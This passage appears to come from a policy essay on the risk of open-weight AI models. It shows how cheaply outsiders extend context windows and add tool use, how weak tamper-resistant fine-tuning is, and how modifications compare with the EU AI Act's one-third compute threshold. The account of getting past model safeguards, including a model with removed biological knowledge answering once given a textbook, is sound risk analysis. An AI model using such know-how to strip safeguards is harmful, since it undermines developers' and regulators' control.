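Download counts don't help much either. A snapshot of Gradient's Hugging Face page shows about 27,900 downloads for the million-token model with 8 billion parameters and 32 for the 70-billion-parameter version. A download might come from a researcher running a benchmark, an automatic copy or a person who tried the model once, so the counts don't show whether anyone completed a long task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a general problem, because people use open-weight models in so many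 places that researchers struggle to track their spread and effects.

The cases establish only that when a popular model had one of these limits, someone with modest resources produced a version without it within days or months and gave it away.

### Judging a model by what it can become

Recent work on open-weight risk treats changes after release as expected. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, that a developer should assess the capability that a well-resourced outsider could extract by fine-tuning. It makes sense to assess a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters and monitoring, but outsiders can modify an open model after its release.

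Under this standard, a developer could claim very little safety credit for a 4,096-token window. The assessor would have to extend the window, add a tool format and a harness, then measure what the model can do.

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might modify a model into four groups. Ordinary users run what they download. Skilled developers have a single machine and public fine-tuning tools. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and engineer agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing comparable to the original developer's. A skilled developer could add most of the window extensions and tool formats described so far, but training a model for long software tasks is closer to the work of a professional team. Tse and colleagues also point out that ordinary users can run whatever a more skilled team publishes.

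They also recommend that developers repeat their safety tests whenever tool use or agent abilities change materially. This covers a developer's own updates, but not tool calling that someone else adds after release.

However, the same framework measures risk against what people can already get elsewhere. By that measure, lengthening Llama 3's window after July 2024 added almost no risk, since Llama 3.1 was free to download. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. Loss of control is the main worry behind keeping models as tools, so their framework gives little guidance on how useful that restriction would be.

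Testing lags behind these recommendations. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They add that simple modifications can raise a model's abilities well above the advertised level, and that these latent abilities are poorly understood in open-weight models.

Their evidence also covers attempts to train models so that fine-tuning can't restore dangerous knowledge. In tests by other researchers, the best of these methods withstood several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. By comparison, YaRN's first round of context extension took 400 steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that lasts for thousands of steps. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes technical protections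 for open-weight models as immature. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle obtaining the training data would be. For software agents it can be a large one, at least until someone publishes the data, since one project spent well over a million dollars on its data.

The most durable protection so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. A short context window or a missing tool interface might add to this protection. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answers. It would be harder to supply such documents to a model that can't search for them and has no room for long ones. These limits would add a step for an attacker, but only until someone removed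 them, and a user could still paste in a short passage.

### The European Union's one-third threshold

Regulators also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have legal duties, which are heavier if the model could pose systemic risks. According to Tse and colleagues (2026), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

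Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 put an indicative number on "significantly". A modifier becomes a provider if

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. The table compares several modifications with that threshold. It uses GPU-hours as a stand-in for computation, and the last row treats DeepSeek's own extension as if an outsider had done it. The figure for Qwen3-14B's original training is a rough estimate, scaled up from Llama 2 7B by the size of the model and the amount of text.

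| Modification | GPU-hours used | One third of the original | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to 80,000 tokens, with LoRA | 64 | 433,000 | 0.01% |
| Llama 2 7B to 128,000 tokens, with YaRN | 384 | 61,440 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to repair software | up to 12,288 | about 2.2 million | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | 890,000 | 13% |

The first row slightly overstates the share, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on H100s, which do more work per hour than the A800s that extended it. None of the four comes close to the threshold. Someone could repeat the YaRN extension of Llama 2 about 160 times before reaching it. Adding a tool format to a small model takes half a GPU-hour to ten GPU-hours, which is negligible compared with the threshold.

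This also applies to changes other than longer windows. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements to finished models, including tool use, better prompts and scaffolding. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. They estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain on a benchmark, and for most of the improvements it was more than five times the original amount. These estimates are loose because they rely on published results rather than new experiments, but they suggest that the computation spent on a change is a poor guide to its effect.

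The high threshold is still defensible, because people publish thousands of fine-tuned models and most pose no new danger. A threshold low enough to cover YaRN's extension of Llama 2, which took about 0.2 per cent of the original computation, would also cover many harmless projects. It would still miss the extension of Llama 3, which took a smaller share. A regulator could instead rely on the wording about capabilities and argue that turning a chatbot into a working agent is a significant change, however little computation it takes. The regulator would then need evidence from tests of the modified model, which a hobbyist is unlikely to run.

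Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. The original developer is best placed to find out in advance what a longer context window and a tool format would add. For a small model, it could make both changes before release for less than a thousand dollars of computing, and test the result while it can still decide not to publish the weights.
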